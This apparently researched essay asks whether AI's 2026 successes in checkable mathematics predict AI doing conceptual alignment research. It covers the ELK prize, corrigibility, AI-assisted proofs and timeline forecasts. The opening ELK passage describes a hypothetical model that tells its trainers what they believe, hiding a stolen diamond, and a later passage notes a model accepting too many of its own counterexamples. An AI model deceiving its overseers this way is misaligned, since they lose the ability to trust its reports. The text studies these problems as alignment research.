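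The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, ran a prize in early 2022 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), or getting a model to report what it knows. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief steals it and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera. The system may be able to tell that the diamond is gone, but its trainers see the picture and believe the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains that ordinary training doesn't fix this, because a model that tells the truth and a model that says whatever people believe get the same reward whenever the trainers can't tell the two apart.

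In the contest described in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed training methods, and the Alignment Research Center looked for a situation in which the model would still learn to give the answer people believed. Once the Center posted such a counterexample, later entries had to address it along with all the existing ones. The Center awarded the prizes at its own discretion and acknowledged that the "rules of the game" weren't fully precise.

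*ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the Alignment Research Center gave eight people a total of $70,000 in the first round. Over the whole contest, the Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The problem remained open, so the prizes can't be counted as solutions. The Center was paying for promising steps in an argument, and a proposal that survived the known counterexamples could still fail against one that nobody had found yet.

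The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds theoretical work as well as experiments, including questions from complexity theory and game theory. A typical question is whether an honest AI debater can win without far more computing power than a dishonest one. Given a formal model of debate, a proof or an impossibility result would resolve the question, and mathematicians could check it. As with the 2018 debate theorem, checking the proof wouldn't show how well the model fits real debates. The funder awards grants before anyone has an answer, so counting them wouldn't measure progress either.

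Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoning agents, has had published problem lists for over a decade. In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, included corrigibility and logical uncertainty in its research agenda. Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that a reasoner hasn't had time to prove. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for doing this well. Roughly, no efficient strategy for betting at the reasoner's probabilities should be able to win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. They then proved that an algorithm meets the standard, although it is far too slow to use in practice.

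A mathematician can check that proof, but the 2014 list couldn't have included it as a problem because nobody had proposed the standard yet. Whether the result solves logical uncertainty depends on whether this is the right standard, which other researchers decide informally by building on the definition or looking for a better one. SiliconANGLE describes a smaller version of this gap in OpenAI's August results. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Finding the right formal statement is often most of the problem in alignment theory, whereas in mathematics it is usually a matter of translation.

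According to Anthropic (2026), First Proof points out the same limit in mathematics, where most modern research consists of working out what the question is, not solving well-specified problems.

### Has AI solved any problems in alignment theory?

It is unclear whether AI resolved any recognised open problem in alignment theory in 2025 or 2026. The major announcements concern mathematics and theoretical computer science. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes results on groups, arithmetic circuits, quantum games and lattices. The October release covers most broad areas of mathematics. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced known alignment failures by raising benchmark scores, but they did not settle a theoretical question.

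The lack of a prominent example is weak evidence that no examples exist. Companies have an obvious reason to try famous mathematical problems, and people notice when one is solved. A modest theorem about debate would attract much less attention, and without a public list of such problems it could easily go uncounted.

The first clear cases will probably be theorems. Debate theory uses tools from complexity theory, where AI has already proved new results, so the formal questions about debate look like reasonable targets. Solving several of them would be real progress in alignment theory, but it would correspond to the first row of the invented example and give little evidence about the 30 problems that require definitions and directions.

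### Problems that change or disappear

Research can also remove a problem from the list without solving it. After the ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center published a paper on formalising the "presumption of independence", the practice of making reasonable estimates by assuming that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. The center described this open problem as central to its approach to ELK. Someone keeping a list from 2022 would have to decide whether progress on the new problem counts towards the old one. Counting it fully would treat a change of plan as a partial solution, but ignoring it would leave out much of the later work.

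A problem can also disappear when someone shows that it rests on a mistake. If a proof showed that no agent could satisfy all four of Soares and colleagues' conditions for corrigibility, the problem would be settled as stated. Developers would still want systems that people can correct, so researchers would probably weaken one of the conditions and start again. A simple count would then include one more solved problem and perhaps one new open problem.

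A record of open problems would be more informative if it had separate totals for problems solved as stated, refuted as stated, restated, and abandoned. The people who pose a problem could also write down in advance which changes to its wording they would accept.

Another option is to list proposals to break instead of problems to solve, as the ELK contest did in effect. People can often agree more easily that a counterexample works than that a definition is right, and a successful counterexample is useful even if the larger problem stays open. People would still have to do the judging for now, because a model that scored its own attempts could greatly inflate the count. In Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 accepted far more of its own counterexamples than people did.

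## What does the history of automated mathematics show?

Mathematicians prove theorems, and they also decide what to define and which questions are worth asking. Computer programs have done some of this work for fifty years. If programs that learned to prove theorems also learned to choose good definitions and questions, AI that learns easily measured tasks might also learn to do conceptual alignment research.

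### Concepts without proofs

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, then a doctoral student at Stanford, completed AM, a program that proposed mathematical concepts and conjectures but couldn't prove anything. It started with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and equality, and some 250 rules of thumb for inventing new concepts and rating how interesting they were. One rule was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to the divisors of numbers and arrived at the primes, which have only two, and at numbers with more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. Lenat hadn't known about the second kind, and later learned that Srinivasa Ramanujan had studied them in 1915. AM also conjectured that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, which mathematicians had proved long before.

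Researchers soon disputed how much AM had found by itself. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna argued that Lenat's thesis described a more general program than the one he had built, and that some of its rules looked tailored to particular discoveries. That same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained AM's results differently. AM stored its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and small changes to such programs often produce something mathematically meaningful. As the concepts grew longer, most changes produced nonsense, and AM stopped finding good new concepts. AM could rate its own concepts, but someone who knew mathematics had to judge which ones mattered. Lenat watched the runs, named promising concepts and could steer the program towards them.

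Later programs of this kind still needed people to pick out the good ideas. Graffiti, which Siemion Fajtlowicz developed in the 1980s, made conjectures about networks, and mathematicians wrote dozens of papers trying to prove or refute them. HR, which Simon Colton developed in the late 1990s, came up with the idea of numbers that are divisible by how many divisors they have, such as 12, which has six. Two mathematicians had already defined these numbers in 1990.

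### Proofs without concepts

Other programs helped with proofs while people kept control of the concepts. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, and a computer checked that none of them can occur in a smallest counterexample. The basic strategy dates from 1879, and Heinrich Heesch had already adapted it for computers.

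The proof of the Robbins conjecture came closer to being a machine's own discovery. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three particular equations are enough to generate all the laws of Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Several good mathematicians tried and failed to answer the question. In 1996 William McCune's program EQP found a proof after about eight days of searching, and the proof was short enough for people to read. But people had chosen both the equations EQP started from and the simpler condition it derived, which Steven Winker had already shown would be enough to prove the conjecture.

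Programs could also check proofs that were too long for people to check. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the way grocers stack oranges. The referees spent years on the proof and reported that they were 99% certain. Hales then led a team that rewrote it for two proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle, and finished in 2014. This removed the remaining doubt but added no new concepts. Proof-checking projects in Lean also depended on teams of volunteers to fill in the details, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts. AI systems have since taken over much of that work.

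In July 2024, after people had translated the problems into formal language, two Google DeepMind systems solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal. A year later, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit, enough for gold. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the best model could solve six or seven of the ten research problems in First Proof's second batch. In all of these tests, the systems were given problems that someone else had written.

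### The record of 2026

AI systems then settled questions that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes the results from 20 May, when OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a well-known conjecture of Erdős, to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis exactly six months later.

| Question | Origin | Settled with AI in 2026 |
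|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distance conjecture | Paul Erdős, 1946 | May |
| Whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids can break down | A Millennium Prize Problem since 2000 | September |
| The Unique Games Conjecture | Subhash Khot, 2002 | October |
| The Riemann hypothesis | Bernhard Riemann, 1859 | November |
| Whether VP equals VNP | Leslie Valiant, 1979 | November |
| How fast the cost of matrix multiplication must grow | Volker Strassen's work in the late 1960s | November |
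| How many operations a Fourier transform needs | The fast algorithm of 1965 | November |

People posed every question in the table, and companies directed their systems at problems already known to be important, so the results are no evidence either way about whether AI can pose good questions. The methods are more informative, since a proof can require new concepts even when the question is old.

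Some of the solutions mostly combined known methods. Erdős had conjectured that among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than n. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that OpenAI's model refuted this with advanced results from algebraic number theory. Its arrangements had about n^(1+ε) such pairs, with ε around 10⁻³⁸. The mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to about 1.014. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes the mathematician Tim Gowers, who thinks no human should get credit for the model's solution, even though it relied on difficult mathematics that people had developed.

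The Navier–Stokes problem was also solved with a known strategy, at least in the stronger version that Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released in November with heavy use of AI. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls this strategy one of the expected paths. The strategy is to compute an approximation to a flow that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, and then prove that an exact solution lies nearby.

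It is hard to tell what is new in most of the other results. Huiberts (2026) points out in *This is normal bad work* that mathematicians are expected to say which steps needed new ideas and which were well known. Huiberts also complains that OpenAI's October papers don't attribute ideas properly. The Fourier transform and the Riemann hypothesis are two cases where someone has described the argument in enough detail to separate its parts.

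### New and old ideas in the Fourier transform result

The Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. For a signal with N samples, the obvious method takes about N² operations, and the fast Fourier transform of 1965 takes about N log N. In October OpenAI published a very slightly faster method, which reduces the log N factor to log N raised to a power just below 1. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, considers it important for theory but doesn't expect anyone to use it soon.

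On 24 November OpenAI proved how many operations are needed. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains the proof. It concerns circuits in which every gate forms a weighted sum of two values that are already available. Such a circuit needs at least a constant times

N × √(log N)

gates, and N × (log N)^(1/2 + ε) gates are enough, however small ε is. At a million samples, the square root cuts the logarithmic factor from about 20 to about 4.5, so the new method can save at most a factor of four or five over the 1965 one, before constants. The Lean proof covers both bounds. A blogger rebuilt it in about four hours and confirmed that the software rejected a deliberately altered theorem with an exponent of 1/3.

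The fast method starts from the Walsh–Hadamard transform, a simpler relative of the Fourier transform that uses only plus and minus signs. In OpenAI's proof, the method processes many inputs together and predicts almost all of the results with a polynomial of low degree, about the square root of log N. The polynomial is wrong only at positions known in advance, and the method repairs those separately. Complexity theorists have used low-degree polynomials that are right almost everywhere since the 1980s, so this half of the proof looks like a new combination of familiar ideas.

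The lower bound, which shows that no circuit can do better, contains more new ideas. Its plan comes from Valiant, who showed in the 1970s that if a small circuit of limited depth computes a transform, the transform's matrix must be the sum of two simple parts, one of low rank (with much repeated structure) and one with few nonzero entries. Proving that a matrix can't be split this way therefore rules out such a circuit. For decades nobody could prove this for a specific matrix with strong enough bounds. OpenAI's proof introduces a quantity called a "price", which measures rank and the number of nonzero entries together, and a construction that removes the limit on depth. The price distinguishes the Fourier matrix from a matrix that only reorders its inputs, even though the two have the same rank.

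OpenAI also used the theory of prices, which comes from a companion paper, to show that the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows as n^(9/4). A definition that helps with two old problems is a small piece of theory, of the kind AM failed to develop. No specialist has yet published a review of the mathematics, so it's too early to say how much the theory adds to earlier ideas.

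OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a similar example. Proofs in this area often use a code that turns each possible answer into a long string, so that a quick random test can catch most cheating. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who has worked on the conjecture for many years, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", but suspects that a more natural one would work. So AI can invent a concept that is good enough to prove a theorem without finding the one a mathematician would want to keep.

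### New and old ideas in the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is, roughly, the claim that the primes are distributed about as evenly as if each whole number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, with errors no larger than chance would produce. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he developed with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

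Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for an analogous problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov needed to bound the number N of points on a curve. He constructed a function that is zero at every one of those points, m times over. A function of degree D can have at most D zeros, counting repeats, so

m × N ≤ D, and therefore N ≤ D / m.

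A zero that repeats m times is also a zero of the function's first m − 1 derivatives, and the bound improves as m grows. The argument was hard to transfer to the primes because there's no obvious way to take the derivative of a whole number.

According to Alpöge, people and Claude contributed at different points. He recognised an argument in one of OpenAI's papers as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He then set out to combine two ideas from a simplified problem, at least one of them new, and found the right setting for them. This led him and Claude to try replacing the missing repeats with a chain of theta lifts, known operations that carry certain highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Claude suggested using a chain of √X links for a weighted count of the primes up to X. Alpöge cites this as one of many contributions by Claude that left him in awe. Claude also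 did most of the technical work in areas that Alpöge hadn't mastered. By his timeline, the project took about six weeks.

In March, Tao had said that people prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge's account fits the second possibility. Tao's first impression was that the proof makes full use of modern work on the Langlands program, which connects number theory with the study of symmetry. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof is evidence that a mathematician and an AI system can make a deep connection between existing theories. It is weaker evidence that AI can do this alone, because this result, unlike other recent ones, seems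 to have needed its human guide's expertise, according to Quanta Magazine.

This division of credit is provisional. Experts told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline makes no sense to them, and he admits to paraphrasing Claude's summaries where Claude knew more than he did. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with AI, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen assumptions stated in classical terms but doesn't fully prove any of them. On 25 November a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of its original length. As people come to understand the shorter version, they may find that the chain of theta lifts is a major new idea or that it was unnecessary.

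In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) welcomes the proof and adds, "Now the work on RH can begin." He means the work of understanding it. In the past, someone who found a proof usually understood it, so mathematicians rarely had to treat finding and understanding a proof as separate achievements.

### A record that search can improve

The hunt for complicated elliptic curves is a search for better examples of something mathematicians have already defined. An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b, and its rank is roughly the number of independent fractional solutions needed to generate all the rest. Nobody knows whether ranks can grow without limit. Noam Elkies found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and people took 18 years to reach 29, according to Spektrum's *KI findet die bisher komplexeste Kurve*.

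In August 2026, Claude found curves of rank 30 and 31. It beat the record within days, according to Bischoff in *AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*. In October, theHigherGeometer (2026) reported that Elkies, Zev Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32. Each record is a single curve, so none of them settles whether ranks have a limit.

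### What forecasters expected

The early AI researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell were far too optimistic about automated mathematics, while most recent forecasters were too cautious. In the table, the 10% and 2050 forecasts come from Williams. The 2035 forecast comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recalls his own forecast in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026).

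| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years (Simon and Newell) | 1958 | Robbins conjecture, 1996 |
| AI will reach Olympiad gold by 2025: 8% (Paul Christiano), at least 16% (Yudkowsky) | 2022 | July 2025 |
| AI is a long way from filling in and verifying the proofs in a research paper (Fortnow) | 2022 | By 2026, AI was finding the proofs itself |
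| Another Millennium Prize Problem will fall by the end of 2026: 10% (superforecasters) | 2026 | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050 (Tao) | 2026 | November 2026 |
| The Riemann hypothesis will fall in 2035 (forecasters, as Yudkowsky reports) | November 2026 | A week later |

No single row proves that a forecaster reasoned badly, since an event with a 10% chance happens one time in ten. But all the forecasts since 2022 were too cautious, and several came from people who knew the subject well. In September 2025, Aaronson judged that AI could help a researcher get unstuck but almost certainly couldn't write a whole good paper (quoted in Willison, 2025). That may have been accurate at the time, but it was out of date within a year.

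There were warning signs before the Riemann proof. A few weeks earlier, AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Under the hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function all lie exactly on a line. The weaker result showed that none is more than 3/8 away from the line, whereas earlier mathematicians couldn't rule out distances arbitrarily close to 1/2. On 19 November, someone asked Aaronson whether the full proof was still several years off. He answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more, and news of the proof arrived the next morning.

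### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The same question about new ideas divides experts on P versus NP, which is the open problem of whether everything with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but nobody knows a way to find one that is much faster than trying every group. Most experts believe P ≠ NP, meaning no fast method exists for such problems.

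On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* of feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Two results from that week prompted this, one of them OpenAI's proof that matrix multiplication can't be as fast as many experts had hoped. Aaronson had never expected any bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP.

The other was the separation of VP from VNP. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables the two still differ only in their signs, but people know fast ways to compute the determinant and none for the permanent. Valiant defined VP and VNP so that they are equal exactly when a reasonably small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that no such circuit exists.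 *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that complexity theorists had regarded VP versus VNP as a warm-up for P versus NP since the late 1970s.

Fortnow also thinks highly of this result, and in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) he calls it the year's most important in the field so far. But on 4 November he wrote that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own, and on 3 December, after the new proofs, he told readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. He doesn't expect a proof in his lifetime, by a person or a machine.

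They disagree about how much remains between the warm-up and the main problem. Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least n^(c·(log n)^(1/3)) operations, for some constant c. The exponent grows without limit, so this eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, but it is far below the roughly 2^n operations of the best known method. The proof covers only circuits that add and multiply, whereas an ordinary program can manipulate the bits of a number in any way. In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed that, if modern cryptography is as secure as people think, a large class of natural arguments can't prove that such programs need many steps. A proof of P ≠ NP would then need an argument outside that class.

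Fortnow's doubt therefore has technical support, but the claim that AI can't find the necessary techniques has little. Fortnow concedes that he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years of his 2022 article, and has given up predicting what it will prove next. Aaronson's feeling isn't an argument either, though it follows from problems he had considered comparably hard. Even if Aaronson is right, AI will have answered a question that people made precise in the early 1970s.

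### How far does the analogy reach?

These results are strong evidence against the view that insight is a barrier to automation. Mathematicians had predicted that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take a new idea, and an AI system supplied at least one of the ideas in the first accepted proof. Prices and the new code for the Unique Games Conjecture are also concepts, whatever their lasting value. The need for insight is therefore not a good enough reason to expect conceptual alignment research to resist automation.

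In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago sceptical colleagues would have named solved Millennium Problems as a sign that it was time to worry, and he objects to people who now ask for some other sign. Scholl and others distinguished solving stated problems from finding the right statement before AI solved any of these problems, so they weren't replacing a barrier that AI had already passed. But the distinction needs to rest on how the two kinds of work differ, not on the fact that AI hasn't yet done the second.

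Mathematics and alignment research differ in how researchers find mistakes. Alpöge generated more than 250,000 pages of argument that he considered unreadable, yet he could find out whether the proof was correct. Rubinstein's team ran all 175,187 files of the Lean version through Lean's checker, and a second, independently written checker accepted the 1.48 million declarations on which the theorems depend. Because the checker rejects every argument that fails, a system can try thousands of bad ideas at little risk. If an AI system wrote 250,000 pages in defence of a definition of corrigibility, people would have to judge the arguments themselves, and they could miss a persuasive mistake.

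A proof checker also needs a statement to check. Volunteers could certify the Riemann proof within a day partly because Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained a definition of the hypothesis. Nobody could add corrigibility to such a library in the same way, because researchers haven't agreed on a definition.

The concepts that AI invented in 2026 also had to pass an easier test than a definition of corrigibility does. The price of a matrix only had to separate the Fourier matrix from simpler ones well enough for the theorem to follow, and any other quantity that did so would have been equally good. A definition of corrigibility has to capture what developers want, and no theorem can establish that it does.

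Mathematicians have faced this harder test too. In 1936 Alan Turing defined what it means for a procedure to be computable. Nobody can prove that his definition matches the informal idea, but mathematicians accept it because other people's very different definitions turned out to be equivalent and nobody has found a convincing counterexample. None of the 2026 results in the table required AI to produce a definition that people had to accept on such grounds, so we can't tell from this history how well AI would do at it. The closest attempt was AM, fifty years ago, which used far weaker methods.

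Alignment researchers also have less theory to build on. The Riemann proof combined results from half a century of number theory, while people have worked on corrigibility as a formal problem for little more than a decade. That shortage would slow a system whose strength is combining known results. But far fewer people have looked for the easy results in alignment theory, so more may be left.

Mathematics may soon provide better evidence, because its easily checked work is becoming easy to automate. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) asks whether the discipline is about to be "solved", as many people say of chess and Go. The comparison is weak in one respect, since a game has fixed rules and a fixed way to win, while mathematicians keep choosing new questions. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) repeats a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for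 understanding, and are a worse one now that machines can produce them without it. Sanderson proposes giving academic credit for "motivated explanations" as well. Mathematicians would have to judge those explanations themselves, just as alignment researchers already have to judge definitions.

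## What can a forecaster infer from the trend about conceptual work?

Neither the time-horizon trend nor the mathematical record of 2026 includes work like defining corrigibility. People hold four views on how the trend bears on when AI will be able to do such work. Some treat the trend as a sign of general ability and expect conceptual skill to follow after a delay. Others use it to date only the checkable part of research. A third group thinks it provides almost no information about conceptual work, and a fourth expects it to matter indirectly, because automated experiments and proofs speed up the people who do that work.

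### One general ability, with a lag

Epoch AI compared models' scores on 15 benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.73. The median correlation was 0.68 between benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. If the categories measured separate skills, the correlation should be higher within a category. Models have also improved quickly on vaguer work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said Claude succeeded at 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months.

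The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, comes closest to this position. It forecasts several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI system that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. A company with a Superhuman AI Researcher would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Only the last clearly includes conceptual alignment research.

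The group has come to rely less on time horizons. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still treated METR's trend as the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) saw "huge weaknesses" in it. Nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how far future growth will outpace an exponential, and according to METR's January note, changing this assumption alone can move the group's date from 2028 to 2050.

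Their preferred method now extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simple version of the model assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19:

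log₂ 19 × 5 months ≈ 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, but the date depends a good deal on the starting value. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4 in April. Starting from 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029, and starting from 4 to about September 2027. In August, Kokotajlo's overall median for an Automated Coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029, and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070.

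The forecasts changed again three months later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

| What the forecast extrapolates | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
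| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Software uplift for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but they all concern AI development, and none of the methods uses a measure of conceptual reasoning. To forecast beyond the Superhuman AI Researcher, the model relies on automated research speeding up progress. Its date for conceptual work therefore assumes that automated researchers that are very good at improving AI will soon build systems that are good at everything else. The group's record is another reason for wide error bars. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive, gave less than a 4% chance to the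 acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest reason for the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

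The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which gives an AI-driven factor of about 1.7, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues use.

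Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it disclosed which important evidence it left out. According to Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, the missing parts include the reasons for crediting the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that they also include the analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't check this. METR's judgments about the cause of the speed-up and about bottlenecks matter most to anyone who extrapolates it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible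 interpretations.

### Dates for the checkable part only

METR's phrase "well-specified tasks" fits a narrower reading of the trend. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, finds the assessment significant but is unsure how well it applies to more complex work, because much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. In its January note, METR likewise claims to infer a rate of improvement only for software and research tasks like those in the suite.

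The best argument against inferring more about conceptual work from the trend is that developers have little reliable feedback to train on for conceptual questions, a point Cooper and colleagues also make. On this view, each new training method lengthens the time horizon but does little to improve how well a model judges arguments. The short internal horizons at OpenAI and Google fit this view, though they have other possible explanations.

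*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of experimental judgment, complicates what a forecaster can infer from the trend. It defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results. The benchmark supplies the problem, so it tests only the other two skills. The model plans experiments for one of eight open-ended AI research tasks, and a coding agent, the same for every model, runs them. The model continues until it has used 40 hours on a high-end graphics processor or 120 hours have passed.

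Sherburn scores experimental taste by the computing power it saves. A model that matches the best human expert's result with half the experimental computing has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured against the best attempt on each task from a group of 24 experts. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If experimental taste counts as judgment, at least one kind of judgment has kept pace with METR's trend.

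The same experiments also support a slower forecast. Performance doubled every 14.6 months when measured by the final score instead of the computing saved, with no change in pace in December. Late in a project, a small improvement may take a lot of computing, so a modest gain in score can translate into a large multiple of computing saved. A forecaster has to choose which measure to extrapolate. The tasks also have scores, and people chose the problems, so TasteVal makes some research decisions checkable that once looked like pure taste, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise a good definition.

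### Almost no information

In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. Witkin writes about software, not conceptual research, but a chart that fails for software could hardly predict when AI will be able to do other kinds of work.

Much of the argument concerns the human baseline. METR found its contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also offered bonuses for success and speed. Witkin estimates that for almost two thirds of the HCAST tasks in the first suite, there was some risk that models had seen the task or its solution in training. On the messier half of the longer tasks, no model in that first study succeeded more than 30% of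 the time.

A constant error in the human task times would shift every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, which is the usual reply to this criticism. Witkin fairly objects that the error probably isn't constant. Specialists might finish a short task only slightly faster than METR's contractors but a long one much faster, which would compress the scale and make progress look slower. METR's tasks span a factor of about 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. If specialists did the longest tasks five times faster and the shortest no faster, with a smooth change in between, the range would shrink to a factor of 2,000, or 11 doublings, and the doubling time would grow by about a fifth. That would matter for a forecast, but the trend would still be steeply exponential. The recent acceleration is more exposed to this error because most of the longest tasks have no measured human time.

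A better argument for this position holds even if METR's data are flawless. A record of software progress doesn't show when conceptual progress happens, so a forecaster needs a second series, measuring conceptual work, to connect the two. Nobody had such a series until recently, but the Conceptual Reasoning Index now provides a narrow one, so people can test the claim that there is no connection. One reader of Witkin's essay argues that the chart clearly contains some signal, so critics should write down how far they expect it to generalise and then check.

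### Faster help for the people who do the thinking

Even if the trend never extends to conceptual work itself, it could affect how soon people finish that work, because a conceptual project also involves coding, experiments, proofs and literature searches. Levent Alpöge's work with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis is an example from mathematics.

Here is an illustrative calculation. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole project speeds up by

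1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

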